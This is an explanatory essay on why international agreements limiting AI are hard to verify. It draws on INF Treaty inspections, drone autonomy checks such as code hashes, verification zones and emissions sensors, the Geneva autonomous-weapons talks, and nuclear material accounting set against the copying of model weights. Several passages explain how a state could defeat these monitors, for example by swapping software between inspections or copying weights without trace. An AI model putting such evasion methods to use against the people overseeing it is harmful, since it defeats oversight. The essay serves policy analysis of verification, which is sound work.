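# Why AI Is Hard to Verify: Software, Rapid Change, Opacity, Dual Use and Diffuse Development

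## What verification requires and which features of AI obstruct it

In arms control, verification is the process of judging whether another party to an agreement is keeping it. States that agreed to limit artificial intelligence (AI), for example by capping the size of the systems their companies may build or by keeping AI out of certain weapons, would need verification to avoid relying on each other's word. Arms control scholars generally consider AI hard to verify, and they cite a recurring set of features to explain why. AI is software, which its owner can alter and copy. It changes fast, and its inner workings are opaque even to the people who build it. Armies and hospitals use much the same technology, and companies and governments in many countries develop it.

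In computer science, "verification" means checking that a program behaves as its designers intended. Mittelsteadt (2021), in *AI Verification*, warns against confusing this with verifying compliance with a treaty. An engineer who tests a drone's targeting program has the code, the drone and the help of colleagues. A treaty inspector may have none of these, and must allow for the possibility that the other side staged what the inspector sees. A program can also work as its designers intended and still violate the treaty.

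In the usual division of labor, monitoring gathers the information for verification and political leaders then judge compliance (Ifft 2014, *Verification Lessons Learnt from Strategic Arms Reductions*). Woolf (2011), in *Monitoring and Verification in Arms Control*, splits the process into five parts. The treaty's text sets out which forces and activities each side is allowed. Monitoring systems collect data on them. Analysts sort the data and compare sources, but the resulting picture is usually unclear in places. Officials then decide whether the other side is complying, a step that Woolf calls "essentially a political, rather than technical, process". If they decide that it is not, their government has to choose a response, which may begin with asking the other side to explain.

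For most of the Cold War, the United States and the Soviet Union monitored each other from a distance with satellites, radar and electronic eavesdropping. Treaties call these "national technical means", which are a state's own instruments that it can use without the other side's cooperation. According to *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025), the two countries verified all their nuclear weapons agreements before 1987 with these alone.

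### A missile factory in the Urals

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 banned all US and Soviet ground-launched missiles with a range of 500 to 5,500 kilometers. It was also the first treaty to put US and Soviet inspectors on each other's soil, according to Rose Gottemoeller's retrospective for the Carnegie Endowment (2007).

The treaty required both sides to destroy their banned missiles and stop producing new ones. The Federation of American Scientists' *INF Continuous Portal Monitoring Inspections*, a chapter from the official history of the inspections, describes how negotiators dealt with one factory in the closed city of Votkinsk. The plant had assembled the SS-20, which the treaty banned, and continued to assemble the SS-25, which the treaty allowed. The two were easy to confuse because their first stages looked alike, their canisters were close in size and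 weight, and they left the plant in similar railcars. But the SS-20 had two stages and the SS-25 had three, and the second stage was 2.87 meters long on the SS-20 and 3.07 meters long on the SS-25.

From July 1988 the United States could keep up to 30 inspectors living at the Soviet missile plant in Votkinsk, for up to 13 years. They watched the plant's gates and patrolled its perimeter day and night, but had no right to go inside. When a railcar big and heavy enough to hold a banned missile came out, they could weigh it, measure it and take an image of its contents to work out the missile's length and diameter. Eight times a year they could also choose a canister and have it opened to look at the missile, so a plant manager could not know in advance whether an SS-20 shipped in an SS-25 canister would be seen. Soviet inspectors lived beside a rocket motor plant in Magna, Utah, with similar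 rights.

The Soviet Union objected to CargoScan, the American X-ray machine, and allowed its use only after the two governments agreed on changes to the equipment and its operation, according to the Federation of American Scientists. Verifying the destruction of missiles was simpler. The Soviet Union had to destroy 1,846 missiles and the United States 846, and during the first two years American inspectors watched each Soviet missile being destroyed (Federation of American Scientists).

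Inspection was workable at Votkinsk because of the nature of missiles. People can count them, and the inspectors knew where the factory was and could watch the gate through which anything that large had to leave. An SS-25 also remained an SS-25 after it left. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, describe another tool from the same treaty, a detector that told the two missiles apart by the neutrons from their warheads. They argue that such checks succeeded because trained experts on either side could repeat a physical measurement against an objective standard, and that AI so far offers nothing comparable.

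Even so, monitoring the gates at Votkinsk could not rule out a second factory elsewhere. The inspections also had an end date, May 2001, after which the treaty was left open to violation, according to The Foreign Service Journal (2020). The United States withdrew from the treaty in August 2019.

### How much certainty is enough

American officials did not expect certainty from these arrangements. Secretary of State George Shultz testified in 1988 that "there is no such thing as absolute, 100 percent verification." They instead used a standard that Mittelsteadt quotes from Paul Nitze, a former deputy secretary of defense: if the other side exceeded the treaty's limits in any militarily significant way, the United States should be able to detect the violation "in time to respond effectively" and so deny the other side any benefit from it. The CIA deputy director's statement on the INF Treaty,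 *DDCI Statement Before the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence*, has nearly the same wording and adds that the prospect of detection and response helps to deter cheating.

Under Nitze's standard, small violations are tolerable, and the amount of monitoring needed depends on what a cheater could gain. Harack and colleagues point out that the Biological Weapons Convention has no verification protocol partly because the great powers thought a covert violation was unlikely to threaten them seriously. Governments that expect AI to decide the balance of military power would presumably see a covert violation as a serious threat and demand extensive monitoring.

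Time matters as much as size. A missile force takes years to build, so a government that learns of a violation late may still have time to react. With AI, it could have much less. In *Proving the Negative*, Daley (2026) writes that a monitoring regime that catches a forbidden AI project only after the developers have finished the system and copied it "provides information, not a warning".

No instrument can measure what counts as significant, or as soon enough. Daley's example is the 1963 attempt to ban all nuclear tests. Seismographs could not always distinguish an underground explosion from an earthquake, so the ban needed on-site inspections. Nikita Khrushchev offered three a year and the United States wanted seven. Both numbers were political judgments about how much doubt a government could accept, not seismologists' findings. The treaty the two sides signed later that year did not ban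 underground tests.

### What inspection gives away, and what it cannot show

The political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, quoted in *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence* (Lamberth and Scharre, 2023), describe a tradeoff between transparency and security. To reassure a rival that it is complying, a state has to allow inspections, and what the rival sees may help it in an arms race or a war. If no level of access would prove compliance without exposing too much, the two sides cannot reach an agreement, even if both would prefer one.

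Harack and colleagues name three things that affect how bad the tradeoff gets: how sensitive the information is, how much irrelevant information comes with the relevant part, and how much the rival's intelligence services already know. Saddam Hussein obstructed United Nations inspectors because he feared that foreign powers would use what they learned about his security apparatus to attack his regime. At Votkinsk, the negotiators eased the problem by keeping inspectors outside the plant and giving them weights and measurements.

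For AI, an obvious check would be to visit data centers, the buildings that house large numbers of computer chips, and confirm that every chip is where its owner declared it to be. A military that depends on those chips will not want to show an adversary where they are. Harack and colleagues think, however, that an inspector walking through a data center would pick up few secrets from seeing the layout, hardware and cabling. The secrets lie in what the chips are computing, which might be intelligence analysis or a company's most valuable development work, but many agreements on AI would need to check those same computations.

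Verification also faces a problem of logic more than secrecy, because it is much easier to prove that something exists than that it does not. A state can prove that it has a nuclear weapon by detonating one, or that it has an AI capability by demonstrating it. To prove that it lacks the capability, it would have to account for every place where the capability might be. It can convincingly explain what one research team does, but it can hardly show that no other team exists.

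Inspectors have ways to cope with this. Agreements usually require each side to declare its relevant sites and objects, which gives inspectors a finite list of claims to test, and intelligence services look for things missing from the list. A limited supply of some essential input also helps. Suppose a country is known to have 100,000 advanced chips, and inspectors can account for the work of 95,000. Any hidden work would then have to run on the other 5,000. This reasoning depends on the figure of 100,000 being right, and a secret chip factory would make it wrong, although a country that spends heavily on its known factories has less money and fewer engineers for hidden ones.

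### How developers build and run an AI model

How developers make AI determines which of its ingredients inspectors could count. Most current AI systems are built around a model, a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values. Building a model takes data, algorithms and compute. The data are the text, images or other material the model learns from. The algorithms are the code that turns the data into a working model. Compute means the chips and the processing they do, which developers measure in arithmetic operations.

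In a training run, the chips pass data through the model, compare its output with the desired one, and adjust the model's values slightly to reduce the error. They repeat this an enormous number of times. Training the largest models takes thousands of chips weeks or longer. The final values are the model weights, which developers store as a file of numbers. Most developers then do a shorter round of training, called fine-tuning, to shape how the model behaves. Running the finished model to get answers or actions is called inference.

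Training leaves by far the largest physical trace of any step. Harack and colleagues estimated in 2025 that training the largest models requires tens of thousands of leading chips and hundreds of millions of dollars. But someone who already has a large model's weights can modify it and run it on a small scale for a few thousand dollars on consumer hardware. Lamberth and Scharre conclude that governments can control AI through compute most effectively during training, and far less effectively once the weights exist. Two developments complicate that conclusion. Developers can now spread a training run over several data centers, and newer "reasoning" models do more of their computing during inference.

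Compute is also the only one of the three ingredients that is physical. Data and algorithms are information, and a state that wanted to show it had kept no spare copy would have to prove a negative. Chips take up space, draw power and come from a small number of factories, so Harack and colleagues, like many others who write about AI agreements, would build verification around chips.

National technical means can provide only some of the information that verification requires. Satellite images can show roughly how large a data center is, and other sources may indicate what hardware it contains. But the same chips can do many kinds of work, and any suitable chip can do a given task, so the building's size reveals little about the computing inside. Spies sometimes learn more, but they can lose access when the other side improves its security, and a government may hesitate to publish their findings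 for fear of exposing how it got them. Harack and colleagues therefore hold that verifying rules on developing and using AI would need the cooperation of the inspected state.

### The lists of obstacles compared

Four of the works above describe obstacles to verifying AI, but they focus on different things. Mittelsteadt asks whether an inspector could tell if AI controls some part of a machine such as a military drone. Lamberth and Scharre also start from weapons, but review more than a century of arms control. When discussing these obstacles, Harack and colleagues imagine regulating every data center and every supplier of its hardware. Fujimoto and Benz compare military AI with biology, where decades of talks failed to produce a verification regime.

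| Feature | Mittelsteadt | Lamberth and Scharre | Harack and colleagues | Fujimoto and Benz |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software | Runs without visible markers | Hard to observe from outside; owner can change it after an inspection | Details of the computing invisible by default | Intangible |
| Rapid change | Not listed | Military uses still emerging | Hardware evolving at all levels | Short development cycles |
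| Opacity | Code that even engineers cannot decipher | Not listed | Regulators need ways to examine models | No accepted way to foresee harmful behavior |
| Dual use | Not listed | General-purpose, like electricity | General-purpose chips do not reveal intent | Civilian and military uses hard to tell apart |
| Diffuse development | Not listed | Many actors would have to agree | Millions of varied chips, many suppliers | Complex supply chains |

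Every list includes the software problem, and the three later ones share rapid change, dual use and diffuse development. The lists treat opacity less consistently. Lamberth and Scharre worry that an inspector cannot see a weapon's software from outside, and Mittelsteadt adds that an inspector who could see it might still not understand it. Mittelsteadt also lists secrecy, which the other works treat as part of the general tradeoff between transparency and security. The overlap is weaker evidence than four separate findings would be, because the three later works all cite Coe and Vaynman. The lists also come from reasoning about the technology and past treaties, not from trial inspections of AI systems.

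Different features of AI obstruct different parts of verification. At Votkinsk the inspectors had to find the object, identify it, count it, interpret what they saw and do all of this in time. Software that its owner can alter makes identification harder, because a weapon with AI may look just like one without it, and a state can load a different program after the inspectors leave. Counting is also harder, because someone can copy a model's weights without removing the original, so nothing is missing to reveal the copy.

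Rapid change makes it hard to complete verification in time. According to *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?* (Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, 2026), the inspection procedures of the Chemical Weapons Convention date from 1997 and still largely hold, whereas AI capabilities change over cycles of 6 to 24 months. An AI inspectorate would therefore have to keep rewriting its procedures. Opacity makes findings hard to interpret, since an inspector who has a model's complete weights still cannot tell from them what the model can or will do.

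Like software, dual use makes identification harder, but it obscures an object's purpose rather than its nature. Andersson Sundén and colleagues contrast sarin, which has no civilian use, with a cluster of chips, which can train both medical models and cyberweapons. Scholars separate a technology's distinguishability (how easily an outsider can tell its military uses from its civilian ones) from its integration (how widely the armed forces and the civilian economy use it). Diffuse development makes the object harder to find in the first place, because there is no single site, like the Votkinsk missile plant, where inspectors could be stationed.

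Harack and colleagues accept most of these difficulties but still consider verification feasible for many agreements. These include rules on what data centers compute, which they think could be verified after a few years of serious preparation. Much of their case rests on hardware. A few hundred dollars' worth of ordinary equipment may be enough to build a cyberweapon, but training even a middling AI system cost at least tens of millions of dollars when they wrote, and the most advanced chips depended on lithography machines from one Dutch company, ASML. They are much less hopeful about AI inside weapons, where the software runs on a mobile device that its owner has strong reasons to keep closed to inspection.

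## Software basis: checking whether AI controls a weapon

Suppose two rival countries agree that their armed drones may strike only if a person has approved that particular strike. One country owns two drones of the same type, each with a camera, a radio, a missile and a program that finds and follows targets. After picking out a target, the first drone sends a picture to an operator and holds its fire until the operator approves the strike. The second fires without waiting for approval. The agreement forbids only the second drone, but the difference between the two may be a few lines of code.

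Governments have been discussing much the same difference in Geneva, in a group of governmental experts (GGE) on lethal autonomous weapon systems (LAWS). The GGE on LAWS's working draft, *Rolling text* (2025), describes such a weapon as one that can find a target, choose it and attack it "without intervention by a human operator". A weapon still fits this description if a person set its target parameters beforehand, so the second drone would count as autonomous even if an officer had instructed it that morning to attack only tanks.

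### Watching from outside

Satellite images would let the rival count the drones on an airfield, measure their wings and perhaps see what hangs beneath them, but these details would be the same for both drones. Lamberth and Scharre point out that an outsider may be able to see a vehicle's sensors but not the algorithm that uses them, and here even the sensors match. An antenna would not distinguish the drones either, because the owner of the second drone also wants to send it orders and receive its pictures.

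Watching the drones in use reveals a little more. If the rival jams every radio frequency over a battlefield and a drone still follows and hits a moving truck, probably no operator approved the strike at that moment. But the owner could reply that an operator had approved the truck as a target before the link failed. The drone might also have trailed a fiber-optic control cable, as some remotely piloted weapons do, and jamming does not affect these cables.

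Behavior that suggests human control is weaker evidence than behavior that suggests autonomy. The owner could program the second drone to exchange encrypted messages with its base and pause before each shot, and an observer could not tell it from the first. Even a real approval message might not come from a person. Harack and colleagues note that a state could have an automated system at the other end of the radio link send the command to fire. Such a drone would still have to stay in contact with its base, which limits how far and how independently it can operate.

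Lamberth and Scharre suggest that states could write some rules about how systems behave. An agreement might set out how an autonomous naval vessel must act near other ships, or how it must signal before it escalates. Other crews could see whether the vessel obeyed, without needing to read its code. Lamberth and Scharre concede that this fails for behavior that outsiders cannot observe, such as the role of AI in nuclear command and control, and that an owner can change a system's behavior with a software update. Outsiders also cannot observe the approval of a drone strike, which happens on a screen in a control room.

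### One inspection of the code

If the owner let inspectors in, they would need the drone's source code, proof that this code produced the program on the aircraft, and enough time to trace the command to fire back to its origin. The first drone would have an instruction that blocks the missile until an approval arrives, while the second would have no such instruction, or one that the owner had switched off.

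Many experts have assumed that inspectors would have to read all of a drone's code, because any unread part might hide a program that commands the weapon. Mittelsteadt agrees that verification looks impossible under this assumption. Militaries are unlikely to disclose all their code, and inspectors would not be able to understand the parts produced by machine learning anyway.

Even a perfect inspection shows only what software was on one drone on one day. The owner can load different software as soon as the inspectors leave, and Lamberth and Scharre observe that this is far quicker and easier than building another missile or a nuclear enrichment plant. They consider inspections a weak option until states find a way to deal with this problem. The speed also makes it harder to meet Nitze's standard of detecting violations in time to respond. A country that has prepared a second version of its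 drone software could convert a whole fleet in an evening, whereas a missile violation starts small because the country has to build the missiles one by one.

### Inspecting only the part that fires

Mittelsteadt's main proposal is to inspect only some of a weapon's subsystems. A drone, for example, has subsystems for tasks such as navigation, communication, targeting and firing, usually with an operating system to coordinate them. The two sides would agree on which subsystems AI must not control and open only those to inspectors, as "verification zones". Everything else would be a "quarantine zone", closed to inspectors, who would assume that it contains AI.

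For the two drones, the weapon release subsystem would be a verification zone and the fuel management system a quarantine zone. The inspectors would first check that the release subsystem contains no AI, then trace where its instructions come from. If a command to fire can arrive from a quarantine zone, they cannot rule out that AI sends it, and the drone fails. If the command can come only through other open subsystems that lead back to a human operator, the drone passes.

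The owner has to keep the zones apart, either physically, by not connecting them, or with a "verification checkpoint". This is a short program that checks every instruction to the weapon and blocks those from unauthorized sources. Some checkpoints could let a source send only certain kinds of instruction. A navigation AI, for example, might be allowed to send the weapon coordinates but not the order to fire. Inspectors could concentrate on the checkpoint, which Mittelsteadt expects to be simple enough for them to understand.

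The proposal assumes that engineers can divide a weapon in this way and that the owner will keep its most secret technology out of the open zones. Mittelsteadt admits that most existing systems are too interconnected and that forcing all instructions through one point could slow a weapon down. States would probably have to introduce the design gradually, as they build new systems. Inspectors would learn how the weapon release works and where its commands come from, and an adversary could use some of that information in a cyberattack.

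The operating system is a harder problem. Mittelsteadt would leave it closed to inspectors because states guard it so tightly. On an ordinary computer, the operating system can read and alter the memory of every program it runs. If nobody has inspected it, the order to fire could come from outside the checkpoint even if the checkpoint's own code is flawless. Harack and colleagues argue that reliable digital verification typically requires looking at every layer of a system. A checkpoint on a separate processor, or a physical gap, would be more convincing, but inspectors would then have to examine the aircraft's wiring.

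Harack and colleagues consider a physical version, in which a neutral party studies the hardware to confirm that the AI has no route to the weapon. Inspectors would have to repeat some form of this check on every drone of that type, and would very likely learn things about the weapon unrelated to the agreement. The owner could also rewire the drone later, although a second inspection, a whistleblower or captured wreckage might expose the change. Neither the zones nor the wiring would show whether the "human source" at the far end of the radio link is human.

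### Looking for AI chips

States that do not want foreign inspectors to read their code could let them look at the chips instead. AI chips do many calculations in parallel, use less precise numbers than ordinary processors, and have fast access to memory. Mittelsteadt concludes that AI probably does not control weapon release if the release subsystem has no such chip and no connection to a subsystem that has one. Inspectors could check this by eye, but they would learn less than from reading code because most of a chip's design is invisible without laboratory analysis.

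The method assumes that AI needs specialized chips. Mittelsteadt relied partly on a McKinsey forecast that chips built exclusively for AI, one type of specialized chip, would make up 70 percent of the chips in AI systems within five years. But ordinary processors can also run AI, though more slowly, and they may be fast enough for a small drone. Mittelsteadt expects the method to work better on large, expensive weapons, whose owners would want the fastest hardware, and recommends it only as a first pass.

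It would do little to distinguish the two drones in any case, because both use AI to find and follow targets and so carry whatever chip that requires. Skipping the operator's approval takes no extra computing. Harack and colleagues discuss having a state show that a weapon has too little processing power, memory or electricity for full autonomy. That could work for a simple weapon that cannot recognize targets, but a drone that can recognize them and only waits for permission already has sufficient hardware.

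### What a hash proves

Inspectors could use a cryptographic hash to check whether the owner has changed the software since the inspection. A hash function computes a short string of characters from a file of any length. SHA-256, a common one, always returns 256 bits, usually written as 64 characters. In Mittelsteadt's example, the 39,808 words of the Book of Genesis in the King James version become a string that begins "675d7731". The same text always gives the same string, but changing one letter gives a completely different one. Nobody can feasibly work backward from the string to the text.

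At the end of an inspection, the inspectors would compute a hash of the drone's software and take it with them. On their next visit, they would compute the hash again. If the two hashes match, the software is identical. The owner reveals almost nothing about the code, because the inspectors never need to keep a copy of it.

Some different files must share a hash, since there are more possible files than hashes, but they are very hard to find. To match the hash of a given program by trial and error, a cheater would need about 2²⁵⁶ attempts. A cheater who writes both a clean program for the inspectors and a forbidden one for use can vary both until a pair matches, but this still takes about 2¹²⁸ attempts, or more than 10³⁸. Weaknesses have turned up in hash functions that reputable standards bodies supported. Mittelsteadt still thinks the best current ones are safe, citing Bitcoin, which depends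 on hashing and would be very lucrative to break.

The mathematics is therefore the strongest part of the check, and the weaknesses come from what the inspectors hash and when. A matching hash proves that a file is identical to the one inspected, but it does not show what the file does. If the inspectors overlooked a hidden route from the targeting program to the missile, the hash will keep matching with that route in place. The check also covers only the files they hashed, so it would miss a second program elsewhere in the drone. Two matching hashes a year apart do not show what the drone ran in between. The owner could install the forbidden version before a mission and restore the approved one before the next visit.

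Legitimate updates cause a different problem. If the owner repairs a fault in the fuel gauge, the hash changes completely, just as it would if the owner had removed the approval step. Inspectors cannot tell from the old and new hashes which change was made, so they have to read the new code. A weapon whose software changes every few weeks would need a new inspection each time.

### Monitoring between inspections

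Mittelsteadt suggests checking the drone between visits with an onboard device that computes the hash from time to time and broadcasts it. No such device existed when Mittelsteadt wrote. It would have to read the running program directly, because if it relied on the drone's own software for the hash, a forbidden program could send the stored hash of the approved one.

Harack and colleagues describe a more elaborate hardware-enabled mechanism, meaning a device in or beside a chip that reports or limits how the chip is used. The two sides would load an approved AI model onto the drone in a facility both had checked. The drone's hardware would encrypt the model with its own key, and inspectors would record a fingerprint of the encrypted model. They could test the fingerprint later, perhaps even on wreckage, without seeing the model. Harack and colleagues know of no existing hardware or facility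 that can do this. They guess that developing this capability might take several years of focused work, and call its feasibility very uncertain.

Another of Mittelsteadt's options is obfuscation, which scrambles a program so that people cannot understand it but it runs as before. Inspectors could keep the scrambled version and compare it with what they find on later visits. This assumes that they cannot undo the scrambling, but Mittelsteadt reports that, according to the US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), breaking the best techniques of the time took about a day's work. Obfuscation also reveals far more than a hash does, because inspectors would leave with a working copy of a rival's weapon software, which they could run to learn its functions and search for vulnerabilities.

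The last of Mittelsteadt's mechanisms works without access to the code. As they process data, electronic devices give off faint electromagnetic signals known as Van Eck radiation. After an inspection, engineers would attach a sensor to the drone and record the patterns its approved software produces. An unfamiliar pattern later would suggest that someone had changed the software, and the inspectors would return. In DARPA-funded research on a nearly identical idea, sensors detected malicious software more than 99 percent of the time.

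That result is limited evidence that the method would work on weapons, because the owner of a computer with a virus wants the sensor to work, while the owner of a forbidden drone does not. Harack and colleagues call the method very speculative and doubt that it would work against a state trying to deceive the monitor. Mittelsteadt adds that the signals drift as chips wear out and that power lines or radar jammers can disturb them, so a drone might set off an alarm whenever it flew somewhere new. Mittelsteadt still considers an imperfect sensor useful, because a doubtful reading can prompt an inspection and a potential cheater cannot be sure of going undetected.

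False alarms could be dangerous, however. Lamberth and Scharre imagine a country that improves its software just before a conflict, for reasons unrelated to the agreement. The monitoring devices correctly detect a change, but the other side wrongly concludes that its rival has just freed its weapons from human control. Inspectors would be least likely to get in and settle the question at such a time, and both governments would be most inclined to expect the worst.

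States could avoid such alarms by building the code into hardware that the owner cannot rewrite. Lamberth and Scharre mention read-only memory and chips whose circuits carry out one set program. The approval step could be built this way, while the rest of the software remained free to change. An owner could still swap the chip, but would have to open up each aircraft, which takes longer than sending out a file and leaves more for an inspector to find. The owner would also be unable to correct mistakes in the fixed part. Harack and colleagues regard a ban on updates to a drone's whole AI model as a major technical and political obstacle.

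### Rules on what everyone can see

Lamberth and Scharre suggest that an agreement could instead limit features that are easy to observe and hard to change, such as a drone's size, weight, endurance or payload, and leave each side free to use any software. If governments feared swarms of small drones that hunt people, they would ban all small armed drones, including those with a human operator. Several Cold War treaties similarly restricted whole classes of missiles, even though the real worry was the nuclear warheads, because it was harder to verify what a missile carried.

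Such a rule would treat the two drones alike, so nobody would need to tell them apart. States might also be more likely to follow it in war. Lamberth and Scharre find that states have generally complied better with complete bans on a weapon than with rules that allow it in some circumstances.

But the rule also bans weapons that nobody objected to, and armies that depend on small drones would lose a great deal. At the same time, it leaves large drones untouched. If the limit were 50 kilograms, a 60-kilogram drone could choose and attack its own targets without breaking the rule. The approach suits cases where the dangerous use of AI is tied to a particular kind of machine, as with swarms. It cannot enforce a general requirement that a person approve every strike, because that requirement applies to machines of every size.

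### The Oxford assessment

Harack and colleagues, in a study from Oxford's AI governance program, rated how well states could verify several kinds of agreement. They rated the verifiability of rules on AI-enabled weapons as "very limited" today and "limited" after five years of serious effort. Rules on the computing inside data centers rated lower today ("no") but higher after five years ("yes").

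Their main reason is the tradeoff between transparency and security, which they consider particularly extreme for weapons. An adversary can use nearly any detail of a weapon's design to devise a countermeasure. They therefore doubt that states would tolerate the inspections needed to show that an AI cannot reach the trigger, or that a drone lacks the hardware for autonomy, even though showing this seems technically possible to them. Methods that check a design without revealing it might change this, but so far such methods are theoretical.

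Software updates are the second reason. To verify a rule about the AI model itself, a state would have to prove both that the model complies and that it is the only model in the weapon. Harack and colleagues found only speculative ways to do both.

Harack and colleagues also examine a 2013 proposal by Mark Gubrud and Jürgen Altmann, of the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, for checking how a state has used its weapons. A drone would keep a record of each strike, including the operator's command, and its owner would hand over a hash of the record soon afterward. If someone challenged the strike months or years later, the owner would produce the record, and a matching hash would prove that nobody had rewritten it. Harack and colleagues think this needs no speculative technology. However, the hash would not prove that the original record was genuine, and human assessors who read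 the record would learn about the owner's operations and equipment. A check that comes years late might still deter some misuse or strengthen a legal norm, but a rival could not rely on it for warning that a fleet had changed.

The ratings are judgments about possible designs for a demanding form of verification. Harack and colleagues looked mainly for technical checks that one state could make directly on another's weapons, at whatever scale it wanted, and gave less attention to measures based on personnel and institutions. By contrast, the verification that states were discussing in 2025 was weak and extremely indirect, according to the same study. Each country would apply its own interpretation of the rules to its own weapons, and others would see almost nothing of how it did so.

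### The Geneva talks

The talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty with 128 member states that already bans blinding lasers, among other things. In November 2026 its members met to decide what should follow from the experts' work. After Russia blocked formal negotiations on an autonomous weapons treaty, they agreed to continue the talks until 2028, as Stanciuc (2026) reports in *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’*. The Associated Press' *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots* (2026) describes this as a softened agreement.

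Verification has had little place in these talks. The December 2025 draft provides for no inspections or other means for one country to check another. States should review the legality of their own weapons, and must have internal procedures for investigating incidents that may have broken the laws of war. They may exchange information about their legal reviews, but only voluntarily and with allowance for national security and commercial secrets. States should also review a weapon again if they modify it so that its selection of targets changes significantly, which would cover some software updates. For the second drone, the country that removed the approval step would also judge whether it was allowed to.

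Delegates changed the draft before the expert group adopted its final report on September 4, 2026. At a preparatory meeting the following week, the group's chair, Robert in den Bosch of the Netherlands, listed what the members had agreed on, according to the United Nations' automatic transcript, *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. His list included a description of the weapons, the application of humanitarian law, human control and judgment, ways to reduce risk, and accountability, but not verification. Austria complained at the same meeting that a few delegations had forced fundamental changes at the last minute and that important paragraphs had disappeared.

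The members could still take up verification before 2028, but they would first have to agree on what an inspector should look for. Russia said at the September meeting that human control is important and that each state should decide the forms and methods of that control. Under that approach, one country could require an operator to approve every strike, while another could count an officer's morning order to attack tanks as human control. The second drone would then comply with the rules in one country and violate them in the other, even if inspectors could read every line of its code.

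## Copying: accounting for a model that can be duplicated

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear plants, relies heavily on bookkeeping. A country declares how much uranium and plutonium it holds, inspectors measure what is there, and a shortfall suggests that someone has removed material. Similar accounts of model weights, which states that agreed to limit AI might want to keep, would show no shortfall after someone copied a model, because copying leaves the original file unchanged.

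### How nuclear accounts balance

The operator of a nuclear plant accounts for its nuclear material by taking the stock at the beginning of a period, adding whatever arrives or the plant produces, and subtracting shipments and known losses. At the end of the period, the operator measures the stock and inspectors check the measurements. The European Nuclear Society defines "material unaccounted for" as the difference between the real inventory and the stock in the account books.

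Suppose a plant starts the year with 400 kilograms of plutonium, receives 800 and ships 900. Its books should show 300 kilograms at the end of the year. If inspectors find 297, the calculation is:

(400 + 800 − 900) − 297 = 3 kilograms unaccounted for

A thief might have taken the missing 3 kilograms, but the material could also be stuck in the plant's pipes, or the scales could be slightly wrong. Inspectors decide how large a loss matters by using a "significant quantity", which the IAEA's safeguards glossary defines as roughly the amount from which someone might be able to make a nuclear explosive, allowing for losses in manufacturing. It is 8 kilograms for plutonium and 25 kilograms of uranium-235 for highly enriched uranium. Three kilograms is less than either, but a thief could reach a significant quantity by stealing that much several times.

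The agency also estimates how long a country would need to turn each material into the metal parts of a weapon, assuming that everything else was ready. The estimate is 7 to 10 days for plutonium metal, 1 to 3 months for plutonium in used reactor fuel, and 3 to 12 months for low-enriched uranium. *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* explains that inspectors should be able to detect a theft in about the same time. A plant's books usually cover a year, according to the Washington think tank FDD (2017), and inspectors also check during the year in case someone takes a large amount at once.

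The method has weaknesses. If a plant handled 8,000 kilograms of plutonium a year and could measure it only to within 1 percent, the error could be as large as 80 kilograms, or ten significant quantities. A cheating operator can also falsify records, replace fuel with dummies, or borrow material from another plant during an inspection, all of which are in the IAEA's glossary. But the operator needs these tricks only because material is missing, and inspectors may find the shortage by testing the dummies or visiting both plants on the same day.

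### Why copying leaves no shortage

Suppose that an AI company declares 210 copies of a model, 200 on the servers that answer its customers and 10 as backups. Inspectors find all 210. The next day an engineer makes another copy and sends it to a secret laboratory. On their next visit the inspectors again find 210 copies, matching the company's records. The company did not need to leave a dummy in place of the copy it sent away, because copying a model leaves the original where it was.

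Inspectors could use a cryptographic hash to confirm that the 210 files are the declared model, and to identify the 211th copy if they ever found it. But the hash would not show them that this copy existed, and whoever held the copy could change its hash by altering a single number in the file.

Weights also have no useful counterpart to the significant quantity. A thief with 1 kilogram of plutonium still needs about 7 more, whereas someone with one complete copy of a model can make as many more as they can store. An account accurate to within 0.5 percent would be excellent for plutonium, but an error of that size in counting the company's 210 copies would be enough to miss the one in the secret laboratory.

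Destroying a copy of a model also does little to show that no others exist. The IAEA can stop monitoring nuclear material once a country has consumed it, diluted it beyond use or made it practically impossible to recover. Similarly, each missile that the Soviet Union destroyed under the INF Treaty left it with one fewer. But if an AI company wiped and shredded its disks in front of inspectors, they would know only that those disks no longer held the model, not whether other disks did.

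Harack and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about training data. They think a state could in theory control its data, but would find it extremely difficult to show convincingly that nobody had copied it. They add that this might become more workable if computer security improved drastically, or if developers made more use of federated learning, which trains a model on private data without revealing the data. Federated learning would not help with the finished weights, which someone still has to store.

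The problem also affects friendlier agreements. A state that gives another state a model for medical research may want proof that the recipient will not adapt the model for military use or pass it on. Harack and colleagues find that this risk of later misuse is the main limit on agreements to share AI knowledge or resources, and they expect better verification tools to ease it only slightly over the next few years. The sending state therefore has to decide whether it can tolerate the risk.

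### A terabyte in 13 minutes

Copying is also fast. If a model has one trillion parameters (the adjustable values that training sets) and each takes up one byte, its weights fill one terabyte, or eight trillion bits. A network link that carries 10 gigabits (10 billion bits) per second would send them in 800 seconds, a little over 13 minutes.

Some current models are about this size. Amazon's Ergo, whose weights the company published on December 1, 2026, has about 1.1 trillion parameters and would take less than 15 minutes to transfer at the same rate. Developers can halve the time by storing each parameter in half a byte, usually with some loss of quality. A copy can also be moved without a network, since a terabyte fits on a pocket-sized drive.

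Nuclear inspectors can work to a schedule because diverted material takes time to become a weapon. In the year between two closings of a plant's books, the same link could send the one-terabyte model more than 39,000 times. Even in seven days, the shortest conversion time in the IAEA's estimates, it could send the model 756 times. The recipient could run the finished model as soon as they loaded it onto suitable chips. Monitors would therefore have to watch continuously, not just visit more often, starting before the training run finished and covering every route by which the file could leave.

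### Once the weights are public

Even perfect monitoring of the developer could not account for every copy of an open-weight model, whose weights anyone may download. If the United States and China had agreed in January 2027 to ban all models as capable as Ergo, Amazon could have deleted its copies and taken down the download page, and inspectors could have confirmed both. But nobody would have had a full list of the people who had downloaded the file in December, let alone the people they had passed it to. Some would have altered their copies, which would then no longer match the original.

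Governments could still forbid Amazon from publishing a successor and punish companies that openly sold access to Ergo. But they could not verify compliance with a rule against possessing the model.

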